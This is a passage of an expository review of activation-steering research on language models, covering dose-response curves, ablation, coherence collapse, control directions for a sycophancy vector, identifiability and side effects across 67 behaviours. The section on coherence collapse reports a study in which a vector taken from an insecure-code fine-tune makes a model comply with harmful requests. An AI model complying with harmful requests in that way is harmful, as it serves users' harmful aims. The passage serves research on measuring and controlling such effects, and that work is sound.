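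On the written answers, steering worked best at the middle layers and had a weaker effect when Blas and colleagues applied it to only some of the generated tokens. One of the 14 models gave almost no usable results. For the other 13, they found the layer and strength with the largest effect on each trait in each direction, then measured ten evenly spaced strengths from zero to that maximum-effect strength. In 89 per cent of the 130 curves, a straight line accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation. Steering one trait also changed others, though usually by less. The questionnaire scores showed no clear pattern across layers.

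The curves end at the strength that worked best, so they don't show what happens beyond it. That strength can be very large: for openness in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was 8 centroid units, or four times the distance between the averages for high and low openness.

The choice of strengths also affects comparisons with other methods. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2026) found that prompting reliably produced traits and emotions but gave poor control over their intensity, while steering vectors gave finer control at a small loss of quality. Blas and colleagues, who share two authors with that study, report that it also found prompting more effective than mean-difference vectors for the Big Five. With their own wider search, they found that the vectors beat prompting in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4 per cent, and that combining the two did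 better still.

### Adding a trait and removing it

*The Steerable Self* compared three ways of changing Big Five traits in small Llama models. Addition both raised and lowered traits, and increased the average score from a judge model by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Directional ablation and steering with a probe's direction had no reliable effect. Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* appears to describe the same project, with slightly different conclusions. There, ablation and probe steering gave partial control at best, agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, and neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction.

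Perhaps adding the direction is enough to produce the trait, but the model doesn't need it because other directions can also produce the trait. But ablation is also a much weaker intervention, since it can remove only the activity already present. In the earlier example, ablation moved the activation by 2, while addition moved it by 5 and could have moved it further. If a neutral question produces little activity along the extraversion direction, ablation has almost nothing to remove. Ablation also always sets the activation to zero, so a researcher can't choose whether to raise or lower it. These limits partly explain why ablation fails a test of two-way control.

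A fairer test would prompt the model to be extraverted, ablate the direction, and compare the result with that of adding the direction at the same size. If the model still behaved in an extraverted way after ablation, while the addition changed its behaviour, that would be better evidence that its extraverted behaviour does not depend on the direction.

The failure of probe steering fits the lesson from the monkey experiments that readable information may not drive behaviour. Blas and colleagues' results suggest that the text used to build the vector matters too. They made a second set of vectors from the model's activations when it answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it. Probes separated these activations perfectly, yet no type of probe-based vector had the strongest effect on the written answers in more than about 2 per cent of comparisons. A mean-difference vector from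 the same activations did no better, at 1.2 per cent, whereas the one from the full statements had the strongest effect in 89.5 per cent.

### Thresholds, slopes and symmetry

Some curves stay nearly flat and then change abruptly. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered GPT-2 from aggressive towards calm text, with strength expressed as a fraction of the activation's length. When strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the probability of anger assigned by a separate classifier fell from 0.945 to 0.041. The model always wrote its most likely next token, so a small change in probabilities could switch one word and change the rest of the text. The text can therefore change abruptly even if the change inside the model is gradual.

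Tests with only a few possible answers can also make behaviour change in steps. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them extraverted. As they raised the steering strength, the number of extraverted choices changed in steps at uneven intervals. Plotting the probability of each option would show whether the underlying change is gradual.

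The slope is the change in behaviour per unit of strength, so researchers can't compare slopes from studies that use different units. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by expressing the dose in terms of behaviour, much as Newsome and colleagues expressed the effect of a current in percentage points of moving dots. Jin and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a small trained network that computes how to move each activation. They then measured the average trait score on ten questions at a range of strengths, fitted a curve, and used it to find the strength for any score they wanted.

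For a target sycophancy score of 40 out of 100, this procedure gave a steering strength of 0.38 for a Llama model, 1.11 for a Qwen model and 0.30 for a Gemma model. On ten new questions, Qwen's average scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 for targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The fitted curve can only rise or stay level, so it is useful for choosing a steering strength but can't show that the score never falls as strength increases.

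If a curve is symmetrical, reversing the sign of the steering strength moves the trait score equally far in the opposite direction. Asymmetry may only mean that the model started near one end of the scale. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a baseline of 93.5 for dependability, which left little room for steering to increase it. For openness, steering up scored 4.91 and steering down scored 4.90. If that scale stops at 5, as these scores suggest, both directions may have reached the limit of the test, which would flatten the curve regardless of what happens in the model.

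### A theory of the curve

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out the shape of the curve in a simplified language model. In this model, a concept is a set of words, and each word is more likely after text about its concept than after other text. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly. It multiplies its activation by a matrix to get a score for every word, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities.

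Adding αv to the activation therefore adds α times a fixed amount to each word's score. For a mean-difference vector, that amount is the word's average log probability after text that expresses the concept, minus its average log probability after the contrasting text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this the log-odds, M(z) for a word z. If p(z) is the word's probability without steering, its probability with steering is

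p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(w) e^(αM(w))

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. A word becomes more likely only while its log-odds are above the average for the words the model would currently choose. Stronger steering raises that average, which overtakes one word after another.

Suppose a model steered towards joy has only three words to choose from. "The" has log-odds of 0, "happy" has 2 and "ecstatic" has 3, and their unsteered probabilities are 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The formula then gives these percentages:

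| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 31 | 69 | 99 |
| 4 | under 0.1 | 14 | 86 | over 99.9 |

"Happy" rises and then falls, while the two joy words together follow an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove both patterns for their model. For a concept C containing |C| words, the average change in a word's probability is

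Δp(C) = [tanh((ν(α) + r) / 2) − r′] / (2|C|)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function, r and r′ are constants that depend on the prompt and the concept, and ν(α) converts the steering strength into a position along the curve. For the target concept, the result always rises with α. But as α increases, most of the concept's individual words become more likely and then less likely, until only those with the highest log-odds remain.

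The theory also describes the damage. The standard measure of a language model's errors is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. For small strengths, it increases by approximately

½Vα²

where V is the variance of the log-odds among the words the model would choose, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small dose roughly quadruples the damage but only doubles the initial gain in the target concept, which is why there can be a useful range at low strengths.

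Real transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer. When αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, only its direction matters after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the model then gives the same next-word probabilities whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy stops rising at that point because increasing α further no longer changes those probabilities.

These predictions were checked in eleven models. The damage was quadratic near zero and levelled off at high strengths, and the concept curves were mostly S-shaped. At a strength of 200, the most likely words under a depression vector included "sadness" and "despair". In some cases, punctuation became the most likely token instead, and the text broke down.

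### Coherence collapse

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) measured how steering affected the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers across 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of famous scientists. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. As strength increased, the trait score typically rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

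These averages cover all trials, so they don't show how coherent the answers were at the best strength for each behaviour. The personality results are also hard to reconcile. As steering strength varied, personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner than persona archetypes such as pirates. But in the comparison with prompting, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for archetypes.

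Researchers can push some traits much further than others before the text loses coherence. Jin and colleagues looked for the highest trait score they could reach while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. With ordinary mean-difference vectors, Qwen reached 89.9 for sycophancy but only 3.3 for "evil".

Fluency checks can miss some kinds of breakdown. Jeong used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict and is usually lower for fluent writing. At ten times the lowest strength, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8 in one Llama model. In a small Gemma model it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because the text had become repetitive and so easier to predict. A fluent answer can also be irrelevant to the question, so researchers need to measure relevance separately.

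Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, recorded a much steeper collapse. They made a vector from the difference between Qwen3.5-27B and a copy trained to write insecure code, then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent. At 3 only 63 were, and at 5 only 4. The researchers wanted to know how often the model gave a coherent answer that complied with the harmful request:

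| Strength | Coherent answers | Coherent and harmful | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 13% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Harmful behaviour was already becoming rarer at a strength of 3, since the model had given 117 coherent harmful answers at 2.5, or 37 per cent of the total. A researcher who tested only the three strengths above and discarded the incoherent answers would miss this decline and see a tall peak at 3. Cao and colleagues avoid the mistake by dividing by all 313. They also warn that the zero at 5 doesn't mean the model has become safe again, since it hardly produces any answers at that strength.

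Discarding incoherent answers can even create a peak where there was only a decline. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at each of three increasing strengths. It gives 100, then 50, then 10 coherent answers, of which 40, 30 and 3 show the trait. The trait appears less often each time, but its share of the coherent answers goes from 40 to 60 to 30 per cent. This could happen if the questions that still get coherent answers are those that bring out the trait most easily. Dividing by all answers instead makes the curve fall when coherence collapses, even if the trait is just as common in the coherent answers. Researchers therefore need to report both rates and the number of coherent answers.

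### More of the trait, or more of its vocabulary?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues get a smooth S-shaped curve from a model in which concepts are only sets of words. We should therefore expect a smooth curve even if steering only made trait-related words steadily more likely, so the curve alone can't show that a graded trait is driving behaviour.

The near-straight lines in Blas and colleagues' study are open to this objection. To save resources in the sweeps, the researchers scored the answers with simple classifiers trained on the same statements that had produced the vectors. The classifiers never saw the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured behaviour through style, so the curves may show only that the answers sounded increasingly like the original statements. GPT-5.1 judged the answers together with the questions, but only in the final comparison with prompting. The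 study therefore provides better evidence that steering changed the content of answers at the best strength than that content changed gradually as strength increased.

Averages can also make a change look more gradual than it is. An average sycophancy score of 50 could come from moderately flattering answers or from a mixture of neutral and gushing ones. Jin and colleagues give sample answers to a question suggesting that modern architecture lacks charm. At a requested score of 20 the model calls the matter nuanced, at 40 it praises the question, at 60 it agrees, and at 80 it agrees emphatically. The scores are evenly spaced, but the behaviour changes from flattery to agreement, so the same intervention may do different things at different strengths. The researchers chose these examples for readability, so they don't show how common such changes are.

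A questionnaire does little to separate a trait from its vocabulary, because its items describe the trait in much the same words. Its results may also disagree with other measures. Blas and colleagues found orderly effects in written answers but not in the questionnaire, whereas Frising and Balcells found reliable effects on forced choices but little effect on open-ended text. The weak effect on text may be because Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the prompt. Blas and colleagues found that steering fewer of the generated tokens weakened the effect on written answers. That doesn't explain why steering had no orderly effect on the questionnaire in Blas and colleagues' study.

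Behavioural measures can test whether steering a trait has effects that the words describing the trait don't mention. Asking a model what it would do partly tests this, but the answer is still a description of behaviour. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) instead reports scores on a range of tasks while steering a feature labelled neuroticism. People high in neuroticism tend to do worse on tasks that require self-control and steady pursuit of a goal, and the steered model's scores for organisation, goal regulation and rule-following also fell. Its score for energy regulation was 0.64 at a strength of −1, 0.55 without steering and 0.45 at +1. A general disturbance would probably lower the score in both directions, so this pattern is better evidence of a specific effect than a drop at +1 alone.

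Other scores fit the neuroticism label less well. Creative skill rose from 0.48 to 0.63 to 0.72 over the same three strengths, and social warmth rose from 0.47 to 0.50 to 0.56. *From Representations to Behaviors* suggests that the feature may make the model's writing more emotionally expressive and richer in associations. If so, the feature may be less related to neuroticism than its label implies.

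## A sycophancy vector tested against control directions

The controls in steering studies are usually random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, examined how much that comparison can show. They set the pass marks before testing one anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B against 960 control vectors.

### Equal length is not an equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can change a model's output by very different amounts, because the later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their vectors by how much each one changed the output on neutral prompts, which they kept separate from the sycophancy questions.

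They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(z) is the unsteered model's probability for the next token z, and q(z) is the steered model's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) ln(p(z) / q(z))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it is large when the steered model gives little probability to tokens that the unsteered model favoured. With only two possible tokens, a change from 80 and 20 per cent to 60 and 40 per cent gives 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

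For a vector v applied at a small strength c, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction, and vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v. If vᵀFv is 4 for one vector and 1 for another of the same length, the first disturbs the model four times as much at equal strength. The disturbance grows with the square of the strength, so halving the first vector's strength makes the two disturbances equal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' formula for the damage done by steering at low strength has the same quadratic form.

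For every vector, Luo and colleagues searched for the strength that gave an average KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. They used only the neutral prompts, so they couldn't tune the strength to improve the sycophancy result. The vectors are matched only on those prompts and over that number of tokens, and they may still differ in how much they harm the model's other abilities.

### Three kinds of control

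The researchers computed the vector as an ordinary mean difference at layer 28. They tested it on 128 two-choice questions and measured the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer as a difference between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Steering raised this difference by 4.23 on average, which multiplies the odds of the non-sycophantic answer by nearly 70.

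They then drew 320 controls of each of three kinds. The first were unrestricted random directions. The second were random directions within the space spanned by the eight perpendicular directions along which the model's activations vary most. These test whether steering along any direction in that space would have worked as well as the sycophancy vector.

For the third kind of control, the researchers rebuilt the vector with the same procedure and pairs of prompts, but flipped the labels of each pair at random before averaging, so the labels no longer consistently marked which answer was sycophantic. They had expected this control to be the hardest to beat.

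| Control | Effect at the 95th percentile | Draws that beat the vector | Adjusted p | Cosine of 0.5 or more with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main axes | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Flipped labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The p-value is the number of controls that did at least as well as the vector, plus one, all divided by 321, then corrected for three comparisons. At a threshold of 0.01, the vector beat the first two kinds of control but narrowly failed against the third, flipped vectors, with an adjusted p of 0.0156. Four flipped vectors did at least as well as the vector, and it would have passed if only two had.

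### Why the flipped vectors came so close

Randomly flipping the labels often doesn't destroy the vector. If every pair of prompts gave exactly the same difference, averaging those differences with random signs would give a multiple of the original vector. This multiple would be short because most of the differences would cancel, but adjusting its strength until the KL matched would undo the shortening. About half of the controls would then be the original vector at full strength, and the other half would be its exact reverse.

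Real pairs differ from one another, but these still had a lot in common. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original. The four that beat the original had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so to pass the test it would have had to outperform near-copies of itself.

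Luo and colleagues show that the spread of these cosines depends on how much the pairs agree. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and v̂ is the original vector scaled to a length of one, the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·v̂) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. For this vector A was 0.61 and the standard deviation was 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because flipping shrinks the part along v̂ and the part across it at the same rate. In 21 combinations of model, layer and set of pairs, the standard deviation was never below 0.44. The control has an awkward consequence: pairs that isolate a behaviour more consistently produce flipped vectors that are harder to beat. The p-value is still valid if the labels within each pair would be interchangeable in the absence of a real effect. But failing this comparison is weak evidence that the vector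 has nothing to do with sycophancy.

After seeing the results, Luo and colleagues compared the effect of each of the 960 controls with its cosine similarity to the original vector. Controls with cosines around 0.30 had 73 per cent of the original's effect, and those around 0.69 had 91 per cent. Reversing the original vector lowered the score by 3.90, so direction matters.

The random directions also raised the score, by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the original vector's effect. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so if opposite pushes had opposite effects, the average should be near zero. It wasn't, which suggests that a disturbance of this size makes the model's answers look less sycophantic whatever its direction.

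Some averages would hide such an effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in four models. The steering vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while random, label-flipped and KL-matched controls all averaged close to zero. But Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, so a disturbance that always raised a score would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other. Label-flipped vectors that resemble the original would also cancel out those that resemble its reverse. The distribution of control effects therefore matters more than their average, but Raj used only 20 controls of each kind per setting and so treats comparisons with that distribution as descriptive.

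### The worst-affected questions

To pass the full test, the vector also had to do better than the controls on the questions it affected worst. Luo and colleagues measured this by the seventh lowest of the 128 effects, which is close to the fifth percentile. For the anti-sycophancy vector it was −1.50, so steering moved the model towards the sycophantic answer on at least seven questions. The vector failed against all three kinds of control, with adjusted p-values of 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. The first p-value implies that about 310 of the 320 random directions did at least as well on this measure. The vector therefore had a large average benefit but unusually bad effects on a few questions.

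Luo and colleagues later ran positive controls to find out whether the test was too strict for any vector to pass. A vector that made models continue English text in French passed both parts of the test in Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model. A vector for making text less toxic passed in the DeepSeek model but not in Qwen3-14B.

So it is possible to pass the test, but the positive controls used 512 questions, 999 control directions of each kind, and a different scheme for flipping labels. They don't show how often a test with 128 questions would detect a vector that protected the worst-affected questions. Also, none of the passes held up under a check that slightly relaxed the assumption that labels within a pair are interchangeable.

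### A correctness direction in six models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used fewer controls but more models. They trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the steering experiments, they learned a direction from 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 617. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the error rate was 61 per cent at a strength of −5, 56 per cent without steering and 52 per cent at +5. This direction changed behaviour, unlike the probe directions in the personality studies.

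The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between strengths of −5 and +5. A negative number means errors became more common.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
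| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction reduced errors in all six models, and this consistency is the strongest part of the evidence. The two controls add less than they seem to. The orthogonal control is nearly the same test as the random one, because Cho and colleagues made it by taking a random direction and removing its component along the learned direction. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, as in the larger Qwen2 model, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given vector, so there is almost nothing to remove. In Gemma, both controls increased errors by more than the learned direction reduced them, so most of the reported 7.3-point advantage comes from the control's increase in errors.

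Cho and colleagues also matched length rather than KL. Comparing −5 with +5 cancels any disturbance that has the same effect at both ends. They counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the listed correct answers than with the incorrect ones, so steering could improve the score by changing the wording. On a separate set of free-form answers, this method and a language-model judge often gave different results.

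Removing the learned direction from the activations reduced a probe's accuracy to chance in five models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness. This result applies to the probe and does not show whether the models need the direction to answer correctly. It is also unclear whether there is a single correctness direction. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, another set of questions, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored almost perfectly there. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08.

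### What else the labels marked

In every pair used to build the anti-sycophancy vector, the non-sycophantic answer began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". The vector may therefore partly represent saying "No", just as Panickssery and colleagues' vectors could have represented the letter A. Outperforming a random direction doesn't rule this out, because a random direction has no particular connection with either word. A bias towards "yes" causes a similar problem when researchers ask a model whether it has noticed an injected concept.

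A better check is to test the vector when the user is right as well as when the user is wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote a prompt of each kind for 64 facts. A vector that makes a model follow the facts should help it correct users who are wrong without making it disagree more with users who are right. They steered Qwen3-14B and the DeepSeek model and scored each model in two ways. Steering raised the score for correcting users who were wrong in all four cases, but lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right in three. This looks more like a general tendency to contradict people than a reduction in sycophancy. In the fourth case, one of the two for Qwen, both scores improved, but the share of wrong users the model corrected fell slightly, from 79.7 to 78.1 per cent.

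Steering seemed to make DeepSeek merely contrary when it was scored on fixed answers, but better at correcting mistakes when it wrote freely. In the free text, human raters found that steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, and no less often to users who were right. Qwen hardly changed.

Answer letters can cause the same confusion. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made vectors from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with each judgement always attached to the same letter. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. In one reassignment, steering moved the models by 3.07 in log probability towards the letter that had originally marked the target judgement, and by 0.97 away from the judgement. These figures exclude the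 average effect of random directions of equal length, so the effect was specific to the vector even though it followed the letter rather than the judgement. On a different task, judging actions as bad, acceptable or good, the effects followed the meaning more than the letter.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

Gao and colleagues also found that a component with 15 per cent of the vector's squared length accounted for 96 per cent of its effect on the letters. Presumably, the rest of the vector could have been quite different without changing the result much. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this more generally in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled versions of it, would produce the same outputs for every prompt and strength. Their main result is that steering vectors are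 not identifiable without further constraints.

The argument starts from an approximation. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output logits o from their unsteered values o₀ to

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each number of the activation. Now suppose that some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and the two vectors produce the same output. Any multiple of v₀ would do equally well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

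For example, suppose an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 10) then have identical effects, so more behavioural data would not help distinguish them, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.45.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that at least some changes to the activation affect the output. These assumptions don't guarantee that a direction with no effect exists. A language model has many more output logits than numbers in an activation, so in principle every direction could affect the output at least slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect most directions to have very little effect, because a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways. The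 Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must have no effect on any of the prompts. It is safer to conclude that many different vectors are nearly equivalent over the prompts that researchers test, at strengths low enough for the approximation to hold.

They also argue that one could transform the whole activation space and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. But that changes the model, so it doesn't supply a second vector for a model with fixed weights.

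Venkatesh and Kurapath overstate how well their experiments support the theory. They steered a Qwen and a Llama model for formality, politeness and humour, and found that adding a random perpendicular component to the vectors made a negligible difference. But the random component alone scored between 96 and 101 per cent as high as the original vector. In high dimensions that component is a random-direction control, and such controls did far less than the real vector in the other studies. Perhaps neither the original nor the random vector moved the scores much, in which case any two vectors would look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted a high correlation between the scores from the original and altered vectors, but the correlations were at most 0.41. Luo and colleagues' controls are better evidence that quite different vectors can have similar effects, since controls with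 cosines of around 0.69 with the original vector achieved 91 per cent of its effect at the same KL.

Extra assumptions could make a vector identifiable. Venkatesh and Kurapath list four:

- The traits vary independently of one another, are not normally distributed, and combine linearly in the activation.
- The true vector has only a few non-zero entries.
- Researchers observe the trait in several settings where the accidental correlations change and the trait's own effect doesn't.
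- The vectors at successive layers are related in a known way.

They didn't compare how well these would work in practice. The third is the most familiar to experimenters, since reassigning answer letters or reversing who is right changes the accidental correlations.

Non-identifiability undermines the claim that a particular vector is the model's representation of sycophancy, though not the finding that adding the vector changes behaviour. It also makes cosines between vectors harder to interpret, because two vectors may differ mainly in parts that have no effect on the output.

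### What each control can exclude

If a vector has a larger effect than random directions of equal length, its length alone can't explain the difference. Matching the KL divergence as well answers the objection that the random directions were weaker interventions. Controls drawn from the directions in which the model's activations vary most test whether a push along any of those directions would be enough. If the vector also has a larger effect than versions computed with flipped labels, the questions and averaging procedure can't explain the effect without the labels. If it does not, the result is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how closely the flipped versions resemble the original.

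None of these controls can separate two things that always occurred together in the labels, such as disagreeing with a false claim and saying "No". Separating them requires new pairs or new test prompts. There is good evidence that the vector in Qwen3-14B has a larger average effect than a random disturbance of the same size, and that reversing the vector reverses the effect. It is still unclear whether the vector reduces sycophancy or mainly makes the model more inclined to disagree.

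## Side effects measured across 67 behaviours

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy may also make a model more likely to disagree, but researchers will discover this only if they measure disagreement. Most steering studies measure the intended behaviour and a few others that the researchers thought to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead drew up a fixed list of 67 behaviours, made a vector for each, and measured how steering one behaviour changed all the others.

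### Building the matrix

The 67 behaviours range from thoroughness, empathy and humour to writing tests for code and refusing borderline requests. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer. They used two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They expressed steering strength as a multiple of the typical length of an activation at that layer, and for each vector they looked for the widest symmetric range of strengths over which the text did not degenerate. They counted a vector as usable only if it moved the score for its own behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 behaviours to steer in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, but they still measured the others as possible side effects.

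They tested each vector on 96 prompts, including coding problems, ambiguous requests and angry complaints, because a side effect on empathy can't appear if no prompt calls for empathy. The model answered every prompt four times at each of five strengths. A larger language model then scored each answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for a behaviour. The average slope over all prompts is M_ij, where i is the steered behaviour and j the measured one. They report the effect as

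Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

where w_i is the width of the range of strengths. If the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the score rises by 5 points per unit of strength, the effect is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points.

Ong and colleagues counted an entry as an effect if its slopes passed a t-test, after a correction meant to keep false positives to about 5 per cent of the effects counted. The steering strengths range equally far above and below zero, so the slopes can miss a general disturbance like the one Luo and colleagues found with random directions, as Raj's averages could.

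### How common the effects were

Steering one behaviour changed another in about a third of the tested pairs in the smaller Gemma model and about half in the other two models, which amounts to between 22 and 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, roughly twice the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. Some were much larger. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this control test was small.

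A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in each matrix of side effects. Vectors that made answers more elaborate also tended to increase initiative and the use of examples, and to make answers less concise. The judge's scoring habits don't seem to explain this, because the leading pattern in its scores for unsteered answers accounted for at most 10 per cent of their variation. About half the individual effects also remained mostly intact after the researchers removed the main pattern.

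Some effects follow largely from how the behaviours are defined. Steering towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points, but the scoring instructions define initiative as volunteering things the user didn't ask for, which a minimal answer leaves out. Ong and colleagues checked whether such pairs of behaviours inflated the number of effects and found that they did not. Pairs that almost never scored high together in unsteered text made up 12 to 17 per cent of the effects, about their share of all pairs.

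A second language model ranked a sample of answers almost as the judge model had, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one author corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 of the behaviours, the corrected ratings reached the preset threshold for agreement with the judge on only four. The study is good evidence that steering changes many things about a model's answers, but weaker evidence that people would describe those changes as the judge did.

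### When A raises B but B lowers A

Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect in each direction, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. When the researchers repeatedly split the prompts in half at random, at least 95 per cent of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

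Researchers often attribute side effects to overlap between steering vectors. If two vectors point in similar directions, steering along one also moves the activation along the other. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if overlap were the only cause, steering along vector A would affect B's behaviour as much as steering along B affects A's.

An example with two-number activations shows what is missing. Let the thoroughness vector be (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, a considerable overlap. Suppose that the later layers produce thoroughness in proportion to the activation's dot product with (1, −1), and disclosure of uncertainty in proportion to its dot product with (0.5, 1). Adding each vector then has these effects:

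| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

Each vector raises its own behaviour, but the first vector also raises the second behaviour, while the second vector lowers the first behaviour. These side effects depend on how the later layers use the activation as well as on the vectors, and the cosine compares only the vectors. Neither behaviour causes the other in this example, so an asymmetry in the matrix doesn't show a one-way causal link. In tests on behaviours held out of the fit, the ordinary cosine explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23 per cent.

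### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues' forecasts add the missing part. From unsteered answers alone, they trained a probe r_j for each behaviour and a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers after the steered one. The forecast effect of vector v_i on behaviour j is then

(W v_i) · r_j

The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the ordinary cosine. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would reach only 0.79 to 0.91, so most of the predictable variation remains unexplained.

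The researchers put more emphasis on predicting whether a behaviour would rise or fall. For the tenth of effects that they forecast to be largest, they got the direction right 68, 78 and 71 per cent of the time in the three models, while always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. But the ordinary cosine scored 66, 75 and 67 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the forecast. Cosine predicts the same direction for one behaviour's effect on another as for the reverse effect, so it must be wrong about one of them when the two differ, but in most pairs they have the same direction. The forecast has a clearer advantage in that it also works for behaviours that no vector can steer, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour. It was worse at picking out the largest effects than a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed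 under other vectors, because some behaviours change easily whatever the researcher steers.

### Three sources of a side effect

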